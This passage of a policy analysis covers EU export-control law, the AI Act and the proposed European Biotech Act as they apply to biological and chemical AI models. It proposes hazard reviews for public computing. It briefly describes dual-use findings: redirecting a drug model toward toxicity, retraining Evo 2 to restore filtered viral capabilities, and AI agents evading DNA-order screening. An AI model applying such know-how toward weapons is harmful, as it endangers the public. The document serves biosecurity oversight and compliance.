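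Some research facilities already check users for export risks. The Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin, which runs large instruments for about 3,000 visiting scientists a year, describes its procedure in BAFA's handbook. Applicants state whether their research is purely peaceful, and a staff panel checks the answer. Applicants also give each participant's nationality and home institution, which the centre compares with sanctions lists and export rules. A EuroHPC hosting centre could add similar questions to its account forms with little extra work.

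### Whether a first public upload needs a licence

Annex I exempts software and technology "in the public domain", meaning made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". A team that wants to publish listed weights might therefore argue that it needs no licence, because uploading the weights puts them in the public domain.

The European Commission rejects this argument. In its view, the exception covers only what is already public, so neither intending to publish nor publishing is enough to qualify. Releasing listed software or technology without a licence could therefore be a violation. The Commission's guidance explicitly includes open-source software among the research outputs affected.

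BAFA similarly exempts knowledge that is "already" generally available and warns that passing on detailed, unpublished results can fall under export control if they relate to listed items. BAFA adds in its description of the *Export Control and Academia Manual (2nd Edition)* that its guidance is not binding and that prosecutors or courts may disagree.

HEECA (2022), an association for export control in higher education, gives British universities different advice. It says that publishing a paper in a form anyone can read is not a controlled act, even if the paper contains controlled technology, though sending the same paper to a foreign reviewer beforehand may need a licence. This interpretation has some logic, because a file on an open website becomes available to everyone at once. But it would let an exporter avoid the control on any blueprint by posting it online. The Commission's interpretation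 fits the wording better, so a team in the EU should follow it.

The available licences are poorly suited to a public upload. An individual licence covers one recipient, and a global licence covers named recipients or countries. The EU's general licence for friendly countries does not work either. In the European Commission's example, a researcher who wants to publish listed technology in an American journal cannot use that licence. It covers the United States, but the researcher knows that people in countries it does not cover will also read the article. The Commission advises discussing with the authority whether to remove the sensitive part or restrict access to it. For a model, removing the sensitive part could mean publishing the general version and withholding the part tuned to a listed agent.

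If the team decides individually who may have the weights, they are not in the public domain, so sending listed weights to each approved user outside the EU needs a licence. A registration form or a fee is not a restriction if anyone can register or pay. Vetting users therefore involves more export paperwork than offering an open download that is already public, and the AI Act's open-source relief creates a similar difference.

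Once the weights are online, other people can generally rely on the exception. The Commission does not hold a researcher responsible for someone else's unlicensed publication, so an unlawful upload could remove the licence requirement for everyone except the team that made it.

### Whether weights count as basic research

The second exception is for "basic scientific research". Annex I limits it to work done principally to acquire new knowledge of fundamental principles or observable facts, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim". A university's vaccine-design model might qualify for the AI Act's research exemption but be too practical for this exception.

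Weights can probably count as a result of research, because the European Commission refers to research output "in any possible form". But the exception covers only technology, so it would not help with software, such as a design program made for a listed DNA synthesiser. (The public-domain exception covers both, although one note in BAFA's handbook limits it to technology.)

The Commission suggests judging whether research is basic by its technology readiness level, which measures how close a technology is to practical use on a scale from 1 to 9. Results from levels 1 and 2 are generally basic research. Levels 3 and 4 need a case-by-case assessment, and anything higher does not qualify. Company funding is another sign that research may not be basic, particularly if the sponsor can review publications or claim exclusive use of the results. BAFA is stricter and says that industry-funded research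 is usually not basic research in the legal sense.

A model built to study how proteins evolve could be at level 1 or 2. A model that proposes changes to a virus, which a laboratory then tests, is probably at level 3 or above. A model specific enough to be listed will often have a practical aim, so the exception is less likely to cover the models that need it. A group that studies a listed virus purely to understand it has the strongest case for the exception, but it should get the authority's opinion before sharing the weights.

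The third exception covers the minimum information necessary for a patent application. The European Commission says this is generally what a patent office requires for filing. An applicant might have to describe how it trained a model, but would rarely have to file hundreds of millions of weights. The exception doesn't allow the applicant to send the full model to a business partner while the application is pending.

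### When someone may use the model for weapons

A model that is not on the list can still need a licence under the catch-all control in Article 4. The control mainly covers use in connection with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, whatever the destination. It also covers military end-use in a country under an arms embargo, but there it mostly concerns parts and production equipment for military goods.

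The exporter's duties depend on how the suspicion arises:

| Situation | What follows |
|---|---|
| The authority informs the exporter that the model is or "may be" intended for such a use | The exporter needs a licence |
| The exporter is aware that the model is intended for such a use | The exporter must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence |
| The exporter only has grounds for suspicion | A licence is necessary if national law says so |

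In Germany, "informed" means that the exporter has received an individual letter about a specific export. BAFA also states in that letter whether it will grant the licence. A general newspaper report about a country's weapons programme would not count as informing the exporter.

According to BAFA, "aware" means positive knowledge. An exporter does not have to notify if it merely thinks a weapons use is possible, or if it negligently fails to notice one. But an exporter also counts as aware if it has adequate sources of information that it could reasonably consult, so a company that has received a partner's project plan may count as aware of what the plan says even if nobody there has read it.

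The European Commission asks more of research organisations in its non-binding guidance. If they know of or suspect a weapons use, they should stop the activity and immediately tell the authority. This is the safer rule for a model, because no one can recall shared weights if the suspicion proves correct.

The public-domain and basic-research exceptions do not help here, since the Commission applies them only to listed items. The European Union wrote both exceptions into Article 8 on technical assistance but left them out of Article 4, which supports the Commission's reading. An exporter could object that the note in Annex I exempts public information from "controls" in general, but the note explains how to apply the list. A university that knew a weapons laboratory wanted its unlisted model would therefore have to notify the authority, even if the work was fundamental science.

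The catch-all control is much less effective against an open release, because it depends on someone connecting the export with a weapons use, and a team that posts weights online usually doesn't know who will download them. A member state could partly close this gap by adding certain biological models to its national list, which Article 9 allows for reasons of public security, including the prevention of terrorism.

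### Technical assistance, general licences and sanctions

Helping someone outside the EU to use or retrain a model can be technical assistance, which includes advice and training. Under Article 8, assistance related to a listed item needs a licence if the authority has informed the provider of a possible weapons use, and a provider who knows of such a use must notify the authority. The rule also covers help given inside the EU to a visitor who lives elsewhere. It depends on residence rather than citizenship. For example, BAFA concludes that an Iranian doctoral student who lives permanently in Australia could work on valves and pumps at a German institute without a licence, because there was no sign of a sensitive use.

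For listed items going to close partners, exporters may be able to use a general licence, EU001, instead of applying for their own. This EU licence covers exports to Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, Liechtenstein, the United Kingdom and the United States. It does not cover exports to Israel, Tunisia or Türkiye, whose organisations can also be eligible for EuroHPC time. It also excludes some sensitive items, so a team has to check that the licence covers its technology.

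Sanctions apply separately and can prohibit a transfer altogether. For example, the EU has reimposed a ban on supplying most listed dual-use goods and technology, including software, for use in Iran.

### Setting up checks and keeping records

In its 2021 recommendation, the European Commission advises research organisations to first assess which of their activities carry export risks and then build a compliance programme with seven elements. The right-hand column applies these elements to a group that trains models.

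| Element | What it could mean for a model |
|---|---|
| Commitment from top management | A written statement that staff must follow export law, with the resources to do so |
| Organisation and responsibilities | A named export officer, and project leaders who report sensitive models |
| Training | Sessions for the people who train and upload models, as well as laboratory staff |
| Export screening | A check before each release, transfer or new foreign account |
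| Review and reporting | Regular audits and a safe way to report a suspected breach |
| Record-keeping | A file on each model version and each recipient |
| Physical and information security | Access to listed weights only for those who need them, with logs |

The organisation decides mainly by screening. It classifies the item, then checks the recipient, the stated use, any sanctions and the risk that the recipient will pass the item on. If the item is not listed, the organisation considers whether the catch-all control applies. It then applies for any licence it needs. Before sending the file, it checks again whether the list or the recipient's status has changed.

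The Commission's guidance needs some adaptation for biological models. Its appendix on sensitive research areas links AI to neural-network chips and neural computers, and biology to pathogens, toxins and laboratory equipment, so a compliance officer who relied on the appendix alone could overlook a protein model.

Exporters of dual-use items must keep records that identify the item, the quantity, the exporter and the recipient, along with the end use and end user where known. These records must be kept for at least five years from the end of the calendar year of the export, so a team that sends a model in January 2027 must keep them until at least the end of 2032. The team should also save the exact version of the weights, its reasons for classifying them as listed or unlisted, and any correspondence with the authority.

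### Misuse inside the EU

Export law covers what leaves the EU. A team in Munich can normally send a model to someone in Madrid without an export licence. However, a few highly sensitive items need a licence even within the EU, and a member state can require one when it knows that a listed item will then leave the EU. The regulation's main controls do not cover an attacker who lives in the EU and downloads the weights there, though criminal law may apply. Germany, for example, prohibits developing biological and chemical weapons or supporting their development, and BAFA interprets "support" very broadly. Such laws punish people who help make a weapon, but they do not require anyone to review a model before a European user receives it.

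### The three cases

The university consortium in case 1 can probably release its general DNA model without a licence. The upload is an export, but the model is probably not listed, so the consortium does not need the public-domain exception. A public release of a second version tuned to a listed virus would be difficult to license, so the consortium should withhold that version and talk to the authority.

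The consortium also has to decide who is responsible for the export. According to the European Commission, this depends on the contracts between the partners and on who has the power to send the item. The consortium agreement could make the university that will upload the weights responsible, and that university would then deal with its national authority. If the consortium chose to approve users individually, it would learn more about them, and a suspicious application could trigger the duty to notify.

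The start-up in case 2 does not export its protein model as long as the weights stay on servers in the EU. Moving them to rented servers in the United States would be an export, although an unlisted model would still need no licence. Neither main exception would cover a design for a listed toxin, because the company sends the design privately to one customer and does the work for commercial reasons. The start-up should hold such designs until it has checked whether it needs a licence. If it learns that a customer is working on a weapon, it has to notify the authority even about unlisted outputs.

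In case 3, the small company plans a straightforward export of its molecule generator. The model has 100 million parameters, which take up about 200 megabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the company could send the weights through a file-sharing link in a minute. The company would be the exporter because it decides to send them. Giving the partner's staff access to the weights on Leonardo would also legally count as an export.

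The company first classifies the version it is sending. If that version is not listed, Article 3 requires no licence. If it is listed because the company rewarded similarity to a listed chemical, none of the exceptions is likely to apply, because the transfer is private, the research has a commercial aim, and a patent application would not require the weights. The general licence might then cover a transfer to a Swiss partner. For a partner in India, the company would have to apply for an individual licence and would normally need a signed statement of how the partner will use the model.

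Even if the generator is unlisted, the company has to check the partner. Suppose the partner is an established drug maker that has published work on the same disease and explains which compounds it wants to find. Nothing then suggests a weapons use, so the company can send the weights without a licence. It should keep a short record of its checks, and the contract should ban weapons use and onward transfer.

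If the partner asks for a version that no longer penalises toxicity, the reason may be innocent, such as research on pesticides or antidotes. But several of the European Commission's warning signs are present if the partner will not give a reason, has no visible record in chemistry and offers an unusually high price. In Germany, under BAFA's interpretation, suspicion alone would not oblige the company to notify the authority, though other member states may have stricter rules. The company should still wait and contact the authority, as the Commission recommends.

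If the partner's documents show that it wants the molecules for a chemical weapon, the company is aware of the use and must notify the authority. It should not send the weights and should stop giving technical advice. The same applies if an employee finds the documents after the company has sent the first version, since an update to the model would be a new export.

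## Reviewing a model's hazards where no rule demands it

A biology or chemistry model can pass every check described so far without anyone asking whether it could help cause serious harm. A team or an AI factory can ask a few questions about this before training and send the worrying projects to an expert. Most models probably add little danger, so fully reviewing every project would waste effort. But the amount of computing a project uses is a poor guide to whether it needs a full review.

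### Whether the models add real danger

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025), Peppin and colleagues argued that today's biological tools are highly capable but unlikely to increase real-world risk. An attacker has to complete a chain of steps, from choosing an agent to releasing it. As Qureshi and colleagues summarise the argument, a tool makes a meaningful difference only if it can change the outcome of that chain on its own.

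Qureshi and colleagues answer with a result from Sandberg and Nelson (2020), who showed mathematically that an attack becomes more likely to succeed when several steps get easier. Sandberg and Nelson assume that attackers' capabilities follow a power law, with many weak groups and a few strong ones.

Both sides can be partly right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an attack has seven independent steps and the attacker has a 50% chance of success at each. The chance of completing all seven is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. If a tool raises the chance to 75% on four of the steps, the total becomes 0.5³ × 0.75⁴, or about 4%, five times higher. Now suppose one of the other three steps has only a 1% chance of success, perhaps because it takes rare laboratory skill. The tool still multiplies the total by five, but only from about 1 in 6,400 to 1 in 1,300. The two sides mainly disagree about how hard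 the hardest step is and how many people would attempt the attack.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assesses tools by linking their capabilities to particular steps in the chain (Moulange and colleagues, *Capability-based risk assessment for AI-enabled biological tools*, 2025). Under this method, two models trained with the same amount of computing can get very different ratings. The method still depends on expert judgement, as Qureshi and colleagues' ratings of ESM3 did.

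Chan and colleagues report that a much larger survey, apparently the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools (2025), identified 1,107 tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The survey assessed 57 leading tools in detail and found that 47 had at least one open-source component. Of the tools it classified as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source.

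They also found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it. This is a good argument for reviewing models before release, since it suggests that developers do not usually restrict the more hazardous ones. The finding doesn't show that anyone has used such a tool in an attack, or that an attacker would succeed with one.

### Evidence from experiments

Most experiments have tested chatbots rather than biological models, and in the early ones chatbots made little difference. OpenAI gave 100 participants tasks related to creating a biological threat. Those with GPT-4 did at most slightly better than those with only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans that teams wrote with and without a chatbot.

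Newer results differ between computer-based and laboratory work. In a randomised trial with 153 participants, chatbots from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete virology-related laboratory tasks, although the novices made modestly more progress on intermediate steps. But in a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with a chatbot were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On a test of specialised laboratory troubleshooting, the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own fields scored 22.1%.

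Chan and colleagues conclude that AI helps mainly with digital tasks and that laboratory skill remains a substantial barrier. But one analysis they cite argues that people overstate this barrier, and found that current chatbots can accurately guide a user through a demanding virology procedure. The chatbots in the laboratory trial are also more than a year old, so its result may understate what a novice could do with newer ones.

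The evidence on biological models themselves is mostly about capability. Researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for phages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked in the laboratory. These phages are very different from human pathogens. Other researchers found that Evo 2's generated sequences poorly preserve some features of natural genomes, including long-range organisation, and that its working phages closely resemble known ones. Chan and colleagues note that resemblance to known sequences does not remove the safety concern.

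Chatbots may also make specialised models easier to use. An AI agent can break a research goal into steps and run other programs to carry them out. With one such system, CRISPR-GPT, junior researchers successfully completed gene-editing experiments. More people may therefore become able to use a protein model that only a specialist can operate today, without any change to its weights.

The best-known evidence in chemistry is still the 2022 experiment in which researchers reversed a drug-discovery model's goal. It showed how easily someone can redirect such a model, but not whether an attacker could make or use the resulting molecules.

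The danger therefore remains plausible but unmeasured. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (Congressional Research Service, updated November 2026) still attributes the worry about misuse to "some researchers". This uncertainty justifies a quick first check of every project and a careful look at a few, but not treating every protein model as a weapon.

### A review that fits a four-day approval

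An AI factory could add four questions to its application form, and a team could ask itself the same questions if the factory doesn't.

| Subject | Usually routine | Needs an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: what should the model predict or design? | Industrial enzymes, crop traits, ordinary drug candidates | How a pathogen spreads, causes disease or escapes immunity; how toxic a molecule could be |
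| Training data: what does the team add to general databases? | Nothing related to dangerous agents | Collections chosen for dangerous pathogens or toxins, or measurements of their traits |
| Capabilities: what could users do that they can't do with public tools? | Get better results on harmless tasks | Write whole viral genomes, or improve a hazardous agent |
| Planned release: who will get the weights or outputs? | The project team, or customers it has checked | Anyone, or a partner the team cannot check |

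A project should go to an expert if its answer for any of the first three subjects is in the last column. The planned release then determines how strict the conditions should be. For example, a wheat model planned for open release doesn't need an expert, but a model that predicts immune escape does need one for the same kind of release.

To answer the question about capabilities, the expert needs to know which traits matter. Chan and colleagues list several that a high-consequence pathogen would probably need, such as transmissibility, virulence and resistance to medical countermeasures. They point out that a new sequence is not dangerous merely because it is new. The expert should also consider which attackers the model might help. A lone attacker would mainly gain information and help with problems, while an organised group could combine the model with its own laboratory skills.

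The project leader can answer the questions, but someone outside the project should check the answers. At a university this could be the biosafety officer or, in Germany, the committee for security-relevant research. A start-up usually has neither, so the AI factories could share a small panel of specialists on call. The panel would need a chemist as well as a biologist, because a virologist may not recognise when a model that generates molecules is worrying.

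A trained staff member could probably check a routine form in less than an hour, well within Fast Lane's four working days. An expert review may take longer, but it does not always have to delay the computing time, because many conditions concern only what happens after training. The factory could approve the project on time and require the team not to share the weights until the expert has finished. But questions about training data need an answer before the run starts, since removing data afterwards could mean training the model again.

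EuroHPC's 2024 call details allowed only acceptance or rejection, so EuroHPC would have to add a clause to its terms to make such conditions binding on a team. Until then, a team could write the conditions into its own project plan. The expert should also be able to recommend refusing a project that no condition would make acceptable.

### What the safeguards achieve and what they cost

The simplest condition is to leave hazardous data out of the training set. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers then trained the model further on data from 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify variants of SARS-CoV-2 that evade immunity. Excluding data therefore makes misuse harder but does not reliably prevent it once people can download and retrain the model. It should work better for an online service that doesn't let customers retrain the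 model.

Filtering takes little computing, but the team has to do it before training, and it may make the model less useful for vaccine research. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists used protein language models to predict immune escape and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. A team working on vaccines may reasonably prefer to keep the data and restrict access to the model.

Developers have also tried to remove hazardous knowledge from trained models, a process called unlearning, or to make the weights harder to retrain. Chan and colleagues warn that safety methods for general-purpose models transfer poorly to biological ones. They see a growing role for interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in checking whether a hazardous capability is gone. Unlearning alone is not enough to justify releasing a model.

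Testing before release can find capabilities that the team did not expect, and it takes little computing. Running the 30-billion-parameter model in case 1 on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 42 GPU-hours, compared with 250,000 for its training. The team should also test whether a short round of further training restores what it filtered out. This training takes about three times as much computing per token as running the model. Testing mainly requires the specialist's time, probably several days.

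A test result that raises no concerns is only weak reassurance, because benchmark scores do not show whether someone could complete the laboratory work, and GovAI found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective. A result that raises concerns is more informative because it gives the team a specific reason to keep the weights private.

In a staged release, a team gives the model to a few users first and widens access later. This gives outside experts a chance to find problems while the team can still withdraw the model. It adds no work during training but delays wider use. EvolutionaryScale similarly limited access by model size, releasing the smallest ESM3 for download and keeping the larger versions behind an online service with safety filters. But Qureshi and colleagues expect the core functions to be the same in all three sizes, so withholding only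 the largest may protect less than it seems to.

With vetted access, the team approves each user. Article 44 of the European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025), a proposed law discussed below, has a checklist the team could use, although the Commission wrote it for sales of products such as synthetic DNA. The supplier asks customers for proof of identity, their institution, evidence that it is legitimate, and the intended use. The supplier also considers the customer's publications and whether their facilities are suitable, and need not repeat the check for five years if the customer's requests stay similar.

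No study cited by Chan and colleagues or Qureshi and colleagues measures how many attackers such vetting would stop. Vetting should deter a lone attacker with no affiliation, but it's weak against insiders, who already have legitimate access. Reviewing applications also takes staff time for as long as the model is available, which is hard for a research group whose funding has ended.

An online service can also screen user inputs and model outputs. Filters based on similarity to known sequences have the same weakness here as in screening DNA orders. In ABC-Bench, a set of computer-based biology tasks, every AI agent tested did better than the median expert at evading DNA order screening. Screening is still worth having because it catches careless requests and leaves a record, but it should not be the only safeguard on a hazardous model.

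### The three cases

The university consortium in case 1 would need an expert to review its model's hazards, because the model can write long DNA sequences, its training data include some viruses, and anyone could download the weights. The expert should see the plan before the consortium uses 250,000 GPU-hours, because excluding viruses that infect people would take a lot of computing time later.

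Reasonable conditions would be to exclude those viruses, test the finished model, and give it to approved researchers for six months before deciding whether to release it openly. The Evo 2 result suggests that a skilled user could undo part of the filtering. If the tests showed that a little further training made the model much better than public tools at a hazardous task, the consortium should keep the weights on its own servers. If the model was no better than what people can already download, withholding it would achieve little.

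The start-up in case 2 could pass the first check on the day it applied, because it trains on general protein data and keeps the weights. The factory could ask it to check customers and screen their requests, which the start-up can set up while the model trains. The answer would change if the start-up later let customers train the model on their own data, because they could then add data the start-up had left out.

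Case 3 shows why a compute threshold alone would fail. Training one version of the small company's molecule generator takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or two GPU-hours. A threshold low enough to include it would cover almost every AI project on a EuroHPC machine. It also could not separate a version built to avoid toxic molecules from one built to produce them, because both take the same amount of computing to train.

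The question about purpose can distinguish them. If every version penalises toxicity, the factory can approve the project within Playground's two working days and remind the company to check its partner. If any version rewards toxicity, a chemist should ask why. The company should also say what else it is sending, since a generator is easier to redirect when it comes with a program that scores toxicity. The company could keep the generator on its own servers and send the partner only the molecules it has checked.

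### Proposals to make review compulsory

A voluntary review depends on the people who would lose time to it. The table compares how five ways of making some form of oversight compulsory would probably affect the three cases.

| Proposal | Who could do it | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the AI Act guidelines | The Commission alone | Possibly covered | Possibly covered | Not covered |
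| Amend Article 51 of the AI Act | Parliament and Council | Possibly covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| List models for export control | Usually the Commission, after international agreement | Covered if the entry includes DNA models | Covered only if the weights leave the EU | Covered if the entry includes chemistry models |
| Screen applications for public computing | EuroHPC | Covered | Covered | Covered, unless the company trains elsewhere |
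| Adopt the European Biotech Act | Parliament and Council | Monitoring only | Monitoring only | Probably outside it |

Qureshi and colleagues suggest three ways to revise the guidelines. The Commission could drop the condition that a model generates language, add an exception to it, or test whether a model is general within a field such as protein biology. None of these would need new legislation. The Commission says it set the language condition because no other type of data gives a model such a wide range of capabilities. Generality within biology could also be hard to judge. Revised guidelines would bring in many harmless protein models while leaving out a narrow one that only predicts immune escape. Most of the added models would face only the documentation duties.

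Parliament and the Council could amend Article 51 to cover narrow models, but they would also have to change the Act's definition of systemic risk. They have just revised the Act without changing that definition, and a company could fairly object to another revision before it has learned to comply with this one.

An entry on the dual-use list would cover models leaving the EU but, as Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge, not misuse inside it. It would also make open releases very difficult to license. A broad entry could therefore burden thousands of harmless collaborations, and a narrow one would need constant updating.

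A screen on public computing would be the quickest to introduce, because EuroHPC could write it into its access terms. It would also cover models that the AI Act exempts as research. A refused team could still train its model elsewhere. At an assumed commercial price of €2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about €500,000 in case 1 and about €4 per trained version in case 3, so the screen would have real influence over large academic models and hardly any over small ones. This limit is a reason to add checks at release, but it does not justify giving out free computing time without asking about hazards.

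### What the European Biotech Act would do

The European Commission proposed the European Biotech Act on 16 December 2025, mainly to make Europe's health biotechnology industry more competitive. The part on misuse explicitly includes AI models used in biology that the AI Act does not cover. The recitals mention both specialised tools and more general models trained on biological sequences, so the proposal addresses the gap that Qureshi and colleagues describe.

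Article 52 would create an Advisory Group on Biosecurity with up to 25 independent experts, appointed by the Commission. The group would monitor the capabilities and risks of biological models throughout their life cycle and help write guidance. If it had reasonable grounds to suspect that a model outside the AI Act's scope posed "biological systemic risk", it would have to send a qualified alert to the Commission and the member states. The group's members could also start an alert themselves if at least half of them agreed. Each alert would name a contact at the developer and give the facts behind the suspicion.

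For a model that the AI Act does cover, the group would instead inform that Act's scientific panel, which could alert the AI Office.

Under Article 53, the Commission would monitor the risk and propose ways to reduce it, including new regulation. After an alert, the Commission and national governments would have to take "appropriate measures" to control the risk, but the article doesn't specify these measures or give anyone a new power to stop a release. It also refers to the wrong paragraph of Article 52, one about dialogue between scientists and industry. The proposal's list of definitions doesn't define biological systemic risk.

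These articles would not bind model developers directly. Developers would not have to register a model, test it or tell the group about it, and the group could not demand the weights or training records. Under the recitals, the group is expected to work closely with scientists and companies, so in practice it would rely on their cooperation. An alert could also come too late if a model was already public.

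Articles 43 and 44 of the proposal would also require anyone who supplies a "biotechnology product of concern" to check that the customer has a legitimate need for it. Universities would have the same duty, except when supplying their own staff. Suppliers would have to refuse suspicious transactions and report them within 24 hours, and companies could face fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual turnover.

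These duties apply only to products listed in the proposal's own Annex I, which is separate from the dual-use list. The recitals give hazardous DNA sequences and benchtop synthesisers as examples, not AI models. But the definition of a product of concern includes software, and the Commission could add new categories without a new law. If it listed a type of biological model, the developer would have to check every recipient. Since the recitals would keep listed products from the general public, offering the model as an unrestricted download would probably become unlawful. Developers should watch this provision, although they could dispute whether model weights fit the definition.

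Chemistry models are largely outside the plan. The monitoring covers AI models "in biological applications", and the proposal defines biological threats as harmful agents such as pathogens and toxins. A generator that designs toxins might be covered, but one that proposes synthetic poisons, as the generator in case 3 could, probably would not be.

### Where the negotiations stand

The Biotech Act is still a proposal. Parliament and the Council must adopt it on an equal footing, according to the European Parliament's *European Biotech Act*. They do not appear to have reached a final agreement by early December 2026.

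In June 2026, health ministers agreed on a position only for an accompanying directive about genetically modified micro-organisms and organs. They held a first debate on the regulation itself, which contains the articles on AI, and left further work to the Irish presidency of the Council of the European Union, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. A Council working party planned to discuss the clinical-trial rules on 9 and 10 July.

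Parliament's health and industry committees lead the work, and the environment committee has given the first opinion, according to EU Reporter. The draft report has drawn at least 857 amendments, judging by the numbering in the European Parliament's *Amendments 603*.

Some of the public argument is about a different part of the proposal. Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026) describes a dispute over longer protection for medicines, and EU Reporter expects political battles over intellectual property incentives. If the biosecurity articles attract less attention, they could pass with little change, or lose detail because few people defend them. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2026), a staff analysis from May, gives a reason to keep them, reporting that a joint risk assessment with member states identified biosecurity risks in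 biotechnology that require mitigation.

*European biotech act* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026) reports that a second Biotech Act, on industrial biotechnology, was due later in 2026. A team should not plan around either proposal until it has seen the final text.

### Objections from open science and industry

Supporters of open science see publishing the weights as part of publishing the result. Other laboratories can then check the claims, find errors and adapt the model to a disease that no company is working on. Requiring researchers to apply for approval favours those whom the reviewers already know. The proposed checklist for legitimate need could have this effect because it counts publications and a track record, which a doctoral student or a new laboratory may not have. The Commission recognises the concern and refers to academic freedom under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

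They can also argue that restrictions come too late. If most leading tools already have open components, withholding one more model inconveniences honest users and leaves an attacker with plenty of alternatives. This argument is persuasive for a model that performs about as well as public ones, but much less so for the first model that can do something hazardous well. A review should therefore compare each model with what people can already download.

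Industry's case is about speed and money. Between 2015 and June 2025, investors put about €25 billion of venture capital into health biotechnology in the EU and €219 billion in the United States, according to the European Commission. Over six years, 66 of the 67 EU biotechnology companies that went public did so outside the EU. The European Parliament's *MEPs' blueprint to strengthen EU biotech and biomanufacturing sectors* quotes the lead MEP on a 2025 parliamentary report on the sector, who called for "coherent, lean, and internationally compatible regulation". A start-up that chose Fast Lane for its four-day answer could reasonably resent an open-ended security review, especially if it had to show confidential plans to experts who also advise its competitors.

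These figures show that European biotechnology companies struggle to raise money at home, but not that hazard reviews are the cause, since such reviews hardly exist for models. The Commission's examples of delay concern clinical trials, where a multinational trial takes 113 days on average to approve. A one-page form is a much smaller burden, but an expert review without a deadline could become a serious one. An AI factory that introduces a review should therefore publish its criteria, set a time limit for the experts, require them to declare conflicts of interest and let applicants appeal.
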